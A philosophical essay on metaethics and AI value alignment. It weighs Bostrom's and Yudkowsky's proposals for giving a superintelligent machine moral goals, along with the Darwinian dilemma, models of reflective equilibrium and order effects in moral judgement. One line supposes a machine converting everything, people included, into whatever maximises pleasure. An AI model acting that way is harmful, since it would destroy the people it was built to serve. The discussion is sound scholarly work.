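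In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses a better version, which he calls *moral rightness*. The builders tell the machine to do what is morally right and rely on its greater intelligence to find out what that is. They supply no moral theory, much as one might tell a doctor to cure a patient without naming the disease. They also don't have to choose whose values to use, from what date, or how much agreement to require. The proposal offers a protection that extrapolation doesn't, because a machine that did what was right would not carry out everyone's extrapolated wishes if they turned out to be vile.

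Bostrom also recognises that doing what is right may be very bad for us. If the pleasure theory were true, the machine might turn everything, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure. He therefore considers a milder instruction, which is to do what humanity's extrapolated wish favours as long as this is morally permissible.

How different this is from extrapolation depends on what "right" means. Bostrom's two instructions are equivalent for an idealising subjectivist who thinks that everyone's idealised values make moral claims true. They are nearly equivalent for Jackson, who thinks that rightness is whatever property fits our moral opinions once debate has matured them, so the machine would have to predict the debate. They are plainly different only for a naturalist like Boyd or Railton. Boyd's machine would study what people need and what holds those needs together, and would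 look at people's opinions mainly to find out what their moral words refer to. It would also face the naturalist's problem with Moral Twin Earth, since a machine that worked out the meaning of "right" from Vera's neighbours might conclude that it should enforce the harbour council's orders.

Spizzirri argues that realism doesn't help the builders even if it is true. Realists disagree radically about which moral facts there are, and nobody has explained how we would know that a machine had found those facts and hadn't just picked up the biases in our behaviour. He is right that believing in moral facts doesn't tell us how to find them, just as a physicist who believes that there is a fact about the age of the universe still has to measure it. But realism does change what counts as a mistake. If Boyd is right, the builders can check the machine's moral conclusions against evidence about people's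 health, friendships and freedom, and a conclusion that leaves people ill and lonely is probably wrong, however many simulated people endorse it.

In 2004 Yudkowsky thought that his proposal already covered the realist's case. He argued that if a chain of moral reasoning is so clear that everyone who hears it with an open mind must accept it, the extrapolated people will accept it too. This reply works only for moral truths that persuade people, and people like Ruth and Railton's Knave would be unmoved by moral truths. If there are many such people, the moral facts could be definite and still have little influence on the result of the extrapolation.

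### What each view makes of the result

If the machine works as its builders intended and reports what people would value, the three views differ on what anyone learns from this.

| | Simple subjectivism | Idealising subjectivism | Naturalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the result constitutive or evidential?** | Neither. It forecasts what people may later approve of | Constitutive if the run is the correct idealisation, evidential if it only approximates it | Evidential, and only as good as the process is reliable |
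| **Which starting point is privileged?** | The speaker's attitudes as she speaks | The values and rules of revision of the person or group, at a date the theory must supply | None, though some starting points make better evidence |
| **What does divergence between runs show?** | That people could come to approve of different things | That there is no single answer, unless some runs broke the rules | That some runs went wrong, unless the question has no definite answer |
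| **When may someone reject a repugnant result?** | Whenever she disapproves of it | Only if the run departed from the correct idealisation | When she has more reason to distrust the process than to distrust her reaction |

A machine scans Mary on Monday and simulates her future a thousand times, with the arguments in a different order each time. Only one set of arguments can persuade her, so every simulation that includes those arguments ends the same way.

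From the thousand runs, a simple subjectivist learns only what Mary will approve of if she hears the arguments. An idealising subjectivist who counts hearing them as the correct idealisation learns what her own standard already requires on Monday. But if her openness to the arguments comes from a bug in her brain, the idealising subjectivist first has to decide whether runs affected by the bug should count. A naturalist learns little more from a thousand runs than from one, because a bug would affect them all and repeating them wouldn't correct the error.

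If someone had drugged Mary on Sunday so that moral arguments no longer moved her, every extrapolation from Monday would end with her still selfish. An idealising subjectivist who starts on Monday must then say that the concert is right, while one who starts on Saturday can say that the shelter is. The naturalist needn't choose a day, because the people at the shelter need help as much as they did before, even though the drug changed what Mary can find out.

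Mary's extrapolated wishes cohere with one another, but they may not cohere with anyone else's. If Ruth goes into the machine with her, they will agree on a rule against robbery, since each wants to keep her own things. They won't agree on whether Ruth should ever give up an evening for the shelter. Yudkowsky's machine would leave that decision to them. The naturalist may agree that it should, perhaps because she doesn't want machines to decide how people spend their evenings, and still think there is a correct answer about whether Ruth should help.

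### Rejecting the answer

Yudkowsky dreads an outcome in which anyone with enough computing power may create conscious beings and torture them. If 80% of humanity would remain selfish however far the machine extrapolated their values, they might agree to this rule because they would lose nothing by it, and they could outvote the 20% who care. He calls this a real possibility and refuses to exclude it in advance, since builders who adjust the procedure until they like the result might as well not use it.

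Christian Rovner, one of the paper's early readers, said that this made him uncomfortable. Yudkowsky replied that Rovner's morality includes rights that hold whatever anyone thinks of them, and the proposal puts those rights to a vote. But he argued that a machine can learn about such a right only by asking Rovner, because Rovner's sense of it "isn't recorded anywhere else". Yudkowsky expected a majority to say later that nobody should have put their rights to a vote. He still wouldn't write the rights in himself, because he thought that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong.

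Yudkowsky's modesty is attractive, but his argument leaves out what a naturalist would say. Rovner's *sense* that torture violates a right exists only in Rovner and people like him, but the machine can find the pain of the beings who would suffer without asking anybody. It does need to learn from people that "right" has something to do with pain. Once it has learned that, a vote by the other 80% is no reason to think that the pain doesn't matter.

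Yudkowsky allows a safeguard. A *Last Judge*, chosen for being tolerant and broad-minded, could look at the predicted outcome and either let the machine go ahead or switch it off, but could not adjust anything. Yudkowsky would permit about three attempts, because builders who keep trying new procedures will end up with whatever result they wanted. He also warns that the judge's horror is a poor guide, because he thinks any good future is bound to contain something that horrifies us. Most Americans in 1800 would have been appalled to see the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

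In 2004 Yudkowsky didn't claim that people's extrapolated wishes make things right. He wrote that the machine's conclusions would have "no moral authority" and that he would be under no obligation to change his mind if he disagreed with them. He made the proposal to avoid imposing his own morality on everyone else. By 2008 he thought that "should", as Mary uses it, refers to her extrapolated question. These views are consistent, because a machine's prediction about billions of people is at best a rough guide to what any one of them would conclude. An idealising subjectivist can therefore let a Last Judge reject the result for the same reason as a naturalist, to catch errors in the machine. If the judge somehow knew that the machine had made no errors, the subjectivist would have no reason to switch it off, but the naturalist might.

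### Would people's values converge?

Yudkowsky gives several reasons for optimism. Many moral disagreements rest on disagreements about facts and would disappear if people knew more. Others come from poor thinking, or from impulses that people would rather not have. He also says that hatreds tend to cancel one another. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforced each other.

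The point about hatred seems right, and it gives some reason to expect agreement against cruelty. But people who love everyone can still disagree about what is good for them. A missionary and an atheist may both want the best for a child but want completely different lives for her. If they knew all the facts about religion, one of them would presumably change their mind. Clara's two possible selves show that full knowledge and good will may not be enough for agreement, since they still disagree about whether a person can wrong the dead.

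In *The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life* (2018), Scott Alexander compares moral theories to railway lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share a track between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so passengers following different lines go the same way. After West Oakland, one line goes north to Richmond and another goes south to Warm Springs. Alexander suggests that ordinary life is like the shared track, where different theories mostly recommend the same actions. People who want more happy lives and people who mainly want to prevent miserable ones can support most of the same policies while creating people is slow and difficult, but they would want opposite things if a machine could create billions of people in an afternoon.

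There is good reason to distrust present agreement as a forecast, because people who agree about every case they have met may disagree about the cases a powerful AI would create, and those are the cases an extrapolation has to settle. People might also agree to avoid futures so different from ordinary life, since many of them dislike all the options.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask whether future decision-makers will converge on moral views that are accurate and that motivate them. Accuracy matters as well as agreement because everyone could converge on a mistaken view. They have argued elsewhere that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value available, but they don't conclude from this that a very good future is unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers were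 trying to build them. Similarly, the chance of a very good future depends heavily on whether people will aim at what is good.

They doubt that enough people will converge on the same values, whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the true view may be too strange to move anyone who learns it. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to end up with the same very specific ones. They think it more plausible that some people will converge and then bargain with the rest. If groups want different things, each might have to give up little of what it cares about. For example, people who mostly want a comfortable life on Earth might give up distant galaxies in exchange for it. But threats could ruin such bargains, since a group can also get its way by preparing to do what others most abhor.

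Bargaining and extrapolation are ways of answering different questions. A fair deal between Mary and Ruth might give the shelter one evening a month even if neither would think that was right, however long she reflected. Each could regard the deal as the best she could get from someone who was mistaken.

It is unclear how much extrapolated people's values would need to converge. Few people would mind if they still disagreed about vanilla and chocolate after a thousand years of thought, because each can eat what they like. Disagreement matters when people can't each have their own way, as with whether the orchard stays in the family, or when it is about what people may do to others who have no say. If extrapolated people all condemned slavery and torture but agreed on little else, a machine that prevented those two things and left the rest alone would still do a great deal of good.

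### The designers' share

Critics of extrapolation often say that no procedure is neutral. Someone decides to imagine people knowing more but not being more devout, to count changes in values that come from conversations but not from pills, and to give each person one vote. These are moral decisions, and the people who make them can't avoid using their own values.

Yudkowsky agrees with most of this. He writes that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision", and that different reasonable starting procedures might settle on different final ones, each best by its own standard. But he thinks the designers can still try to be fair, and he offers them a test. He asks what advice he would give al-Qaeda's programmers if they were about to build such a machine and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake, and then he follows that advice himself. He would tell them to allow for being wrong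 and to consult everybody, rather than write in their favourite principles. They would give him the same advice, since they think his values are wicked.

The test excludes many plans, including any that simply let the designers get their way, but it doesn't produce a neutral procedure. The programmers in his example hope that everyone will accept Islam if the machine extrapolates far enough, and he hopes for a different result. They can agree to consult everyone and still disagree about how long the simulated people should reflect and whom they should talk to. A devout designer could also argue that reflection requires prayer.

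Spizzirri thinks that appealing to people's preferences about how to settle conflicts between values doesn't help, because those preferences are themselves values, and people disagree about them too. He makes a similar point about constructivists, who might suggest programming the correct procedure of moral reasoning and letting it produce the content. Several philosophers have proposed such procedures, but they expect different things from them, and records of how people behave can't establish which procedure is correct.

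Some procedures may still be less arbitrary than others. The designers of a thermometer choose its liquid, glass and scale, and their choices affect the reading, but we can check it against other thermometers and against boiling water. For a naturalist, the values of the machine's designers are likewise a possible source of error, which she can look for by asking whether the machine's conclusions ignore somebody's needs. An idealising subjectivist can check a procedure only against more people's judgements, and he has already seen how hard it is to choose an idealisation without circularity. The best he can do may be to try many reasonable procedures and rely only on conclusions that all of them produce. This applies Yudkowsky's plan for Clara's arguments to the procedures themselves, and designers would still have to decide which procedures are reasonable.

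### Hedging between the views

An AI builder who doesn't know whether subjectivism or naturalism is true might look for a plan that works tolerably well either way. In Bostrom's plan, the machine tries to do what is morally right, but if it concludes that there are no moral facts of the required kind, it follows humanity's extrapolated wish or shuts down. This fallback helps if the machine can tell whether such facts exist, but not if it confidently finds moral facts that aren't there.

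Worley (2019) concentrates on that last danger in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*. He argues that rejecting a safe design is much less harmful than trusting an unsafe one, so when we can't tell which philosophical assumption is true, we should choose the assumption that would do the least harm if false. He uses a small example to compare the assumptions. Alice wants to eat cake and wants nobody else to have any, and Bob feels the same about pie. The obvious answer is to give Alice cake and Bob pie.

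Suppose there are no moral facts, but the machine believes that there are and that the Golden Rule is one of them. It reasons that since Alice wants others not to eat cake, she ought not to eat it either, and it reasons the same way about Bob and pie, so both go without. Now suppose the Golden Rule is a moral fact, but the machine assumes that there are no such facts. It finds that Alice and Bob both like fairness and adopts fairness as its rule, which agrees with the Golden Rule only some of the time, by luck. Worley concludes that assuming anti-realism is safer than assuming realism, because any moral facts will probably have left traces in what people want. He thinks the safest option is *moral scepticism*, by which he means leaving open whether there are moral facts. A sceptical machine can start with fairness and change its mind if it learns more.

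Scepticism seems the sensible choice of the three, but the argument against realism is weaker than it looks. The realist machine goes wrong because it is certain of a moral claim and of a bizarre application of it, but a realist needn't be certain of any moral claim. Boyd and Railton both think people have held false moral views for centuries, and a machine built on their assumptions would treat its moral conclusions as open to correction.

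The example also judges success by whether Alice and Bob get what they want, which favours antirealism. Worley says that a machine needn't follow moral facts that contradict human preferences, and if preferences settle the matter, assuming realism can bring little benefit and some risk. In the slaveholding town, a machine that learned its rules from what people wanted would have found 900 people who approved of slavery. The slaves' wishes and the low morale that Railton describes might also have been evidence of moral facts, but a machine would recognise that evidence only if it had some reason to give those wishes more weight than the majority did.

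## When moral reflection can be relied on

A machine that keeps an open mind about moral facts, as Worley recommends, needs a way to revise its moral views, and so does any person who is unsure of hers. In the example, Joel chose to study for a year because he had a 90% chance of finishing with the right values. Whether anyone's reflection is that good depends partly on what "good" means, and naturalists and idealising subjectivists mean different things by it.

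For a naturalist, a way of reflecting is *reliable* to the extent that it leads people to moral views that match facts the reflection did not create. Reflecting is then like diagnosing an illness. A doctor can follow the textbook perfectly and still misdiagnose her patient, because the textbook may be wrong.

For an idealising subjectivist, reflection is reliable to the extent that it carries out the right idealisation without error. In this respect it is like recounting votes. Counters who overlook a box or add up a column wrongly can announce the wrong winner, but if they count every valid vote correctly, they cannot be wrong about who won.

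The subjectivist and the naturalist can both say that Clara reflects badly if she is exhausted or misremembers what she promised her father. Only the naturalist can add that she might reflect without error and still reach a false conclusion, so he needs evidence that careful reflection tends to lead to the truth. The subjectivist doesn't need that evidence once he has settled which procedure for reflection is right, but he does need evidence that real people come close to following it.

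### The Pebblesorters

Yudkowsky's fable about the Pebblesorters, creatures who care only about the sizes of pebble heaps, shows reflection working well in the subjectivist's sense. The Pebblesorters can't say what makes a size correct. One of their leaders built a heap of 91 pebbles, and his followers built many more like it. Over several centuries, the cleverest Pebblesorters came to suspect that 91 was incorrect, and eventually every such heap was scattered. Human readers can see that a heap is correct if its number of pebbles is prime, and that 91 is incorrect because it is 7 times 13.

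The leader was wrong by a standard in his own head, which is how Yudkowsky thinks people can be mistaken about morality.

But the Pebblesorters' success doesn't show that prime heaps matter. In *No License To Be Human* (2008), Yudkowsky denies that approving of itself on reflection makes a way of thinking correct. If five people explore a city and each draws a street map, the maps will roughly agree because they describe the same city. If one person instead stays at home with the blinds closed, invents a map and makes four copies, the five maps will agree even better, but they will be useless for finding a street.

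Yudkowsky also considers an *anti-inductor*, who thinks that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Her predictions keep failing. If a friend points this out, she replies that a method that has failed so often is bound to work tomorrow. That is good reasoning by her own standards. People who trust induction because it has worked so far are also reasoning in a circle. Yudkowsky still uses induction, but he doesn't think the circle is what makes it work.

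He takes the same attitude to human values. He judges acts by them but doesn't think that human approval makes an act right. A Pebblesorter could likewise say that it judges heaps by Pebblesorter values but doesn't think that Pebblesorters' approval makes a heap correct.

The anti-inductor loses her bets, so other people can see that her method is faulty. It is much less clear what a Pebblesorter would lose. Naturalists such as Boyd and Railton think that bad moral reflection is like bad prediction, because it leaves people ill, lonely or rebellious whatever they believe about it. A subjectivist can agree that it has those effects but ask why someone who doesn't care about them should count them as losses.

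### Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky explains what he means by a missing licence with a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a short list of axioms from which one can prove most ordinary facts about whole numbers. A mathematician can accept each proof in such a system as she comes to it. She can also add a new axiom which says that everything the old system proves is true, and the result is a stronger system. What she can't do is build a system that vouches for itself in general, because of this result:

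> If a system can prove "if P has a proof in this system, then P is true", then it can prove P.

A system that could prove such a statement for every P could therefore prove everything, including that 2 = 1. To see why, suppose that a system has proved "if there is a proof that 2 = 1, then 2 = 1". Logicians know how to write a sentence, S, that refers to itself and says "if there is a proof of S, then 2 = 1". The argument then runs as follows:

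1. Suppose there is a proof of S. Checking a proof is routine arithmetic, so there is also a proof that S has a proof.
2. Combining that with what S says gives a proof that 2 = 1.
3. The system vouches for any proof that 2 = 1, so 2 = 1.
4. We have now shown that if there is a proof of S, then 2 = 1. But that is exactly what S says, so we have proved S.
5. Since S has a proof, and S says that in that case 2 = 1, it follows that 2 = 1.

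The theorem also limits how far one reasoner can trust another. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* describes a consequence that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff drew from it. An agent that relies only on proof must use a strictly stronger system than another agent to show in general that the other agent's conclusions will be true. An agent that wants to rely on its own future reasoning has the same problem.

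Comparing morality with mathematics is helpful up to a point. If someone asks Mary why she ought to help at the shelter, she can talk about the people there, just as a mathematician can produce a proof. Adding that her moral reasoning always leads to the truth would give no further reason to help.

The comparison breaks down because people mostly don't reason by proof, not because human memory is limited. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources, but those reasoners still work by proof. Joel's 90% is an estimate of his own reliability, and holding it doesn't let him prove that 2 = 1. The anti-inductor's beliefs may be consistent too, so her problem is different from that of the system that vouches for itself.

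The theorem doesn't refute idealising subjectivism either. An idealising subjectivist defines what is right as whatever results from the right procedure. This definition is stated from outside the procedure, as a mathematician might define a "theorem" as anything that Peano arithmetic proves. It causes a problem only if people can use it as a premise while they are reflecting, because they could then defend any conclusion on the ground that they were about to reach it.

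### Five judges

Someone who can't vouch for her own judgement can ask other people. Suppose that five judges consider a yes-or-no moral question, that the two answers are equally likely beforehand, and that each judge is right 70% of the time. If they judge independently and all say yes, the chance that they are right is

0.7⁵ ÷ (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 0.168 ÷ 0.1705 ≈ 98.6%.

If four of them copied the first, their agreement adds no evidence, so the figure stays at 70%.

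Even a small chance of copying makes a unanimous verdict much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the four copied and a 90% chance that everyone judged independently. If the verdict is unanimous, the chance that it is right is only about 87%. Independent judges all agree only about 17% of the time, whereas copiers always do, so unanimity raises the chance of copying from 10% to about 39%.

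Judges who have never met can also fail to be independent. If all five grew up in the slaveholding town, they may have learned the same excuses from the same sermons. If their upbringing makes each of them right about slavery only 30% of the time, a unanimous verdict is wrong 98.6% of the time. If a former slave and a slaveholder's daughter both conclude that slavery is wrong, their agreement is better evidence than that of ten neighbours, because whatever might have misled one of them probably didn't mislead the other.

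An idealising subjectivist can use the same arithmetic if he treats the judges as predicting where the right idealisation would lead. But if he thinks the agreement of five careful judges *makes* an answer right, the remaining 1.4% chance of error disappears, and he has no reason to care whether the judges copied each other unless his procedure forbids copying.

### The Darwinian dilemma

All human judges share an evolutionary history that might mislead them. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. In every culture, people tend to think that they should stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite opinions would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those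 who have groomed them or shared food with them.

Street thinks natural selection influenced our moral judgements indirectly, by shaping unreflective tendencies that in turn shaped the judgements people reach when they reflect. If we had evolved to be more like lions, men might often feel that circumstances called for killing another man's children, the mothers wouldn't hold it against them, and our considered moral opinions would have differed accordingly. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and that her argument depends on the outline being right.

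Street argues that a realist has to say whether the pressures that shaped our values had anything to do with the moral truth. If they didn't, we are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer, and we could reach the truth only by luck. Street doesn't think reflection solves this problem, because people can assess some of their values only by relying on others. If most of the values we started with were mistaken, so were the ones we used to correct them, and we can't rely on reflection to fix the errors.

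Suppose instead that the evolutionary pressures on our values were related to moral truth. The realist will then probably say that ancestors who could see moral truths survived better than those who couldn't. Street calls this the *tracking account*. She treats it as a scientific hypothesis and argues that a rival, the *adaptive link account*, is better. On the rival account, thinking that a favour deserves a favour helped our ancestors because it got them to return favours, whether or not it was true, much as a reflex gets a hand off a hot surface. She thinks this explanation is clearer, tells us more about why people have the values they do, and doesn't require independent moral truths.

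Naturalists can answer the complaint about extra truths more easily than other realists. The needs on which Boyd bases goodness, such as food and company, already appear in any evolutionary account of why parents look after their children. So the ability to notice and be moved by a child's hunger could have spread because it kept children alive, and could also be an ability to detect a moral fact. David Copp, who thinks moral truths concern the rules that would best help a society meet its needs, similarly replied to Street that selection could have brought people's moral beliefs close to the truth without favouring them for being true. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the tracking relation directly and argues that the three main objections to it fail. Other realists try to do without tracking. According to *Reason monolithism* (2023), T. M. Scanlon's theory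 avoids tracking but faces another version of the dilemma.

The naturalist's reply seems to me about half successful. Selection favoured parents who noticed their own child's hunger more than a stranger's, and it presumably favoured revenge and suspicion of outsiders wherever those helped people survive and reproduce. If a theory like Boyd's is right, we should therefore expect people to be fairly good at telling what hurts and much worse at telling whose pain matters. Slaveholders, for example, used whips to make people work because they knew very well that whipping hurt.

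Boyd also has to explain how he knows that goodness consists in meeting needs. If he relies on moral convictions, selection helped shape those too. Street says that, among naturalist theories, her dilemma applies only to those that make value truly independent of our attitudes. Jackson's theory is at least partly exempt, since the opinions people would reach after enough debate determine what "right" refers to. Boyd and Railton could answer that we also use our eyes to check our eyes. But checks on eyesight can reveal errors, as when a stick looks bent in water but feels straight. Railton's theory allows some checks of this kind, because a society that ignores a group's interests should show signs of strain even if everyone approves of it. Those signs are evidence that the society is ignoring somebody's interests, but they can't show that ignoring them is wrong. To conclude that, the naturalist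 still relies on a moral conviction that she has no independent way to test.

Street's own constructivism avoids the dilemma. If evaluative truths depend on what people value, evolution helped determine those truths rather than leading us towards or away from them. The drawback is that the lion-like people would be making no mistake if they still approved of killing other men's children after all their reflection.

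### Is reflective equilibrium enough?

Street's remark about dirty tools applies to the method of reflective equilibrium, which Clara could use to fit her judgements and principles together. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath criticise the method without mentioning evolution. They imagine someone who starts with the conviction that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. He could apply the method flawlessly and still hold that view at the end. Few people would call the view reasonable because of that, so a person's starting beliefs matter a great deal. Kelly and McGrath grant for the sake of argument that each person would reach a single equilibrium, but they deny that people with different starting points would reach the same one.

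Until recently nobody could say much about how often that happens, because nobody had described the method precisely enough to test. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into a computer model. An example that Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, runs through the model shows how it works. The simulated agent starts with three verdicts:

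- A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- A bystander may switch a runaway trolley onto another track, so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.

The agent can also adopt the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. This principle implies the verdicts about the judge and the push but contradicts the verdict about the switch.

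The model gives every combination of verdicts and theory a score:

score = (weight × account) + (weight × systematicity) + (weight × faithfulness)

*Account* is high if the theory implies the agent's verdicts and little else. *Systematicity* is high if a few principles imply a great deal. *Faithfulness* falls as the agent gives up its initial verdicts. The three weights add up to one. The agent chooses the theory that scores best with its present verdicts, then the verdicts that score best with that theory, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

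With weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the agent adopts the principle and gives up its verdict about the switch. This choice scores 0.99 under the model's formulas, whereas keeping all three verdicts as separate principles scores 0.91. For an agent with weights of 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50, the same two options score 0.97 and 0.99, so it would do better to keep its verdicts. The two agents know the same facts and started with the same opinions. Beisbart and colleagues point out that it was therefore premature for critics to call reflective equilibrium too conservative, because whether it is depends on weights that hardly anyone had specified.

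They proved that the process always stops and that the score never falls during it. They then ran it from 500 random starting points on a set of seven sentences and their negations. In 95% of the runs the agent stopped at the best available score, and in 75% of those it reached a *full* equilibrium, in which the theory implies all of the agent's verdicts and nothing else. In another 500 runs they varied the weights instead, and the figures were 88% and 65%.

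If an idealising subjectivist accepts the best-scoring state as the standard of what is right for the agent, these results measure reliability in his sense. The agent missed that standard in 5% of the first set of runs and 12% of the second, because it can get stuck in a state that it could improve only by changing its theory and its verdicts together. A naturalist learns much less from the results, because nothing in the model represents whether pushing the man is wrong. A high score shows only that the agent's opinions fit together, so the believer in random killing could score as well as anyone.

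### Do different people end up agreeing?

Freivogel used the model to find out how often agents converge. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each linking seven sentences and their negations, and started two agents with different random commitments on each set. Of the 26,000 runs, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium. In 10,440 of these, or 77%, only one full equilibrium was possible. In the rest, the agent could reach different equilibria from the same starting point, because it sometimes had to choose at random between equally good steps. This is the same problem Clara had with the orchard, though here it doesn't depend on which friend speaks first.

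In 2,444 pairs, each agent had exactly one full equilibrium. The two agents reached the same one in 648 of these pairs, or 27%.

Freivogel also asked a less demanding question, which was whether the two agents could combine their views without contradiction. The results depended on the weights:

| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | Pairs that reach the same equilibrium | Pairs with compatible views at the start | Pairs with compatible views at the end |
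|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% |

Compatibility rises in every row, which is better than the critics predicted. But part of the rise comes from agents resolving hidden contradictions in their own views. Many of the random starting points contain such contradictions, and an agent with one counts as incompatible with every other agent. On a finer measure of how similar two agents' views are, the average rose from 0.46 to 0.57 with the middle row's weights but hardly at all with the bottom row's.

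Agents agree more when they care more about having a systematic theory. But this agreement may not be good evidence, since it could come from their shared preference for simple theories. For a naturalist, it is good evidence only if simple moral theories are more likely to be true, which the simulations can't establish. For a subjectivist, the person whose values are in question must care about simplicity, and Clara may not.

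In a further test on 30 sets of arguments, Freivogel started agents from all 2,186 possible sets of commitments. They typically ended in only about 22 full equilibria, so the method rules out most combinations of views. But in all 30 cases, every sentence was accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is pluralist but does not permit every set of views. He adds that people who discovered such differences would probably keep revising their views, whereas his agents never learn of one another.

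Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, are less hopeful. They built a different model, in which every agent is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and still found it surprisingly hard for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. They attribute this to the details of how people reconcile principles with cases, which can lead even people with the same starting point to different equilibria.

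Both models start from artificial opinions, but real people's opinions are far from random. If nearly everyone starts out thinking that pain is bad, real communities may agree much more than the simulated ones do. Whether that should reassure a naturalist depends on why people start out thinking this, which is the question Street raised.

### The order of the cases

Experiments on philosophers give more direct evidence about human reflection. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral puzzles to more than 300 professional philosophers and to larger groups of other academics and non-academics. Some of the puzzles were trolley cases like the ones above, which participants saw in different orders. People who considered the push before the switch were more likely to judge the two cases alike. The order affected the philosophers about as much as it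 did everyone else.

It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is the more worrying result for anyone who relies on reflective equilibrium, because people are supposed to use principles to correct their judgements about cases, and here an accidental influence on the judgements had spread to the principles.

In a second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether several hundred philosophers' judgments were affected by the order of trolley cases and by the wording of a choice between two responses to a deadly disease. Making some participants wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said that they were experts on those issues or had held a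 stable opinion beforehand. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested ethicists and laypeople for five known biases in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022). The ethicists did a little better than laypeople in some cases but were still subject to some of the biases.

For a naturalist, order effects limit how reliable moral reflection can be, because whether it is permissible to throw the switch doesn't depend on which puzzle somebody read first. Suppose 20% of people would call it wrong after reading about the push and permissible otherwise. Each of them is wrong in one of the two orders, so even if everybody else is always right, people's average reliability across the two orders can't be above 90%.

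An idealising subjectivist can treat the influence of the order in which someone reads cases as a mistake in carrying out the procedure for reflection, provided that the right procedure excludes such influences. Most people would probably want it to, since hardly anyone defends an opinion by saying that she read the cases in a certain order. But if a person's views still depended on the order after years of thought, the subjectivist would have to say something different, because there may be no correct verdict that she missed.

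These experiments concern judgements that people make in minutes, so they are weak evidence about what years of argument would do. But they suggest a simple precaution. Someone who is about to give up a conviction because of a sequence of cases can show the same cases to a friend in the opposite order. If the friend reaches a different conclusion, the order was partly responsible for the change of mind.

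### Artificial moral reasoners

In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) holds that an AI would have an ethics of its own, as opposed to rules its designers gave it, only if it derived moral principles for itself, intended to act on them, and revised them when it found inconsistencies. Lu doesn't think current language models do this, and compares the difference to that between Deep Blue and AlphaGo. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching through huge numbers of moves under rules that people had written. AlphaGo found new strategies in the game of Go, which human professionals began to study.

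A machine could meet all of Lu's conditions and still be a Pebblesorter, because the conditions concern whose ethics it is, not whether that ethics is good. People knew that AlphaGo's strange moves were insights rather than blunders because the moves won games. A machine's strange new moral principle could be tested in a similar way only if the naturalists are right that there is something to measure.

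In *Making Metaethics Work for AI* (2018), Michał Klincewicz and Lily Frank argue that building realism into a machine that gives moral advice is riskier than building in anti-realism, but that anti-realism removes much of the reason to build one. In the slaveholding town, for example, a machine designed to discover moral facts might mistake the majority's approval of slavery for a moral fact and report it with the authority of a scientific instrument. One designed to serve the townspeople's attitudes would not present its advice with that authority, but it would keep their bias and might help them act on it more efficiently.

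Asking a thousand copies of either machine wouldn't help. They would have learned from the same town, so their agreement would provide about as much evidence as one copy's answer.
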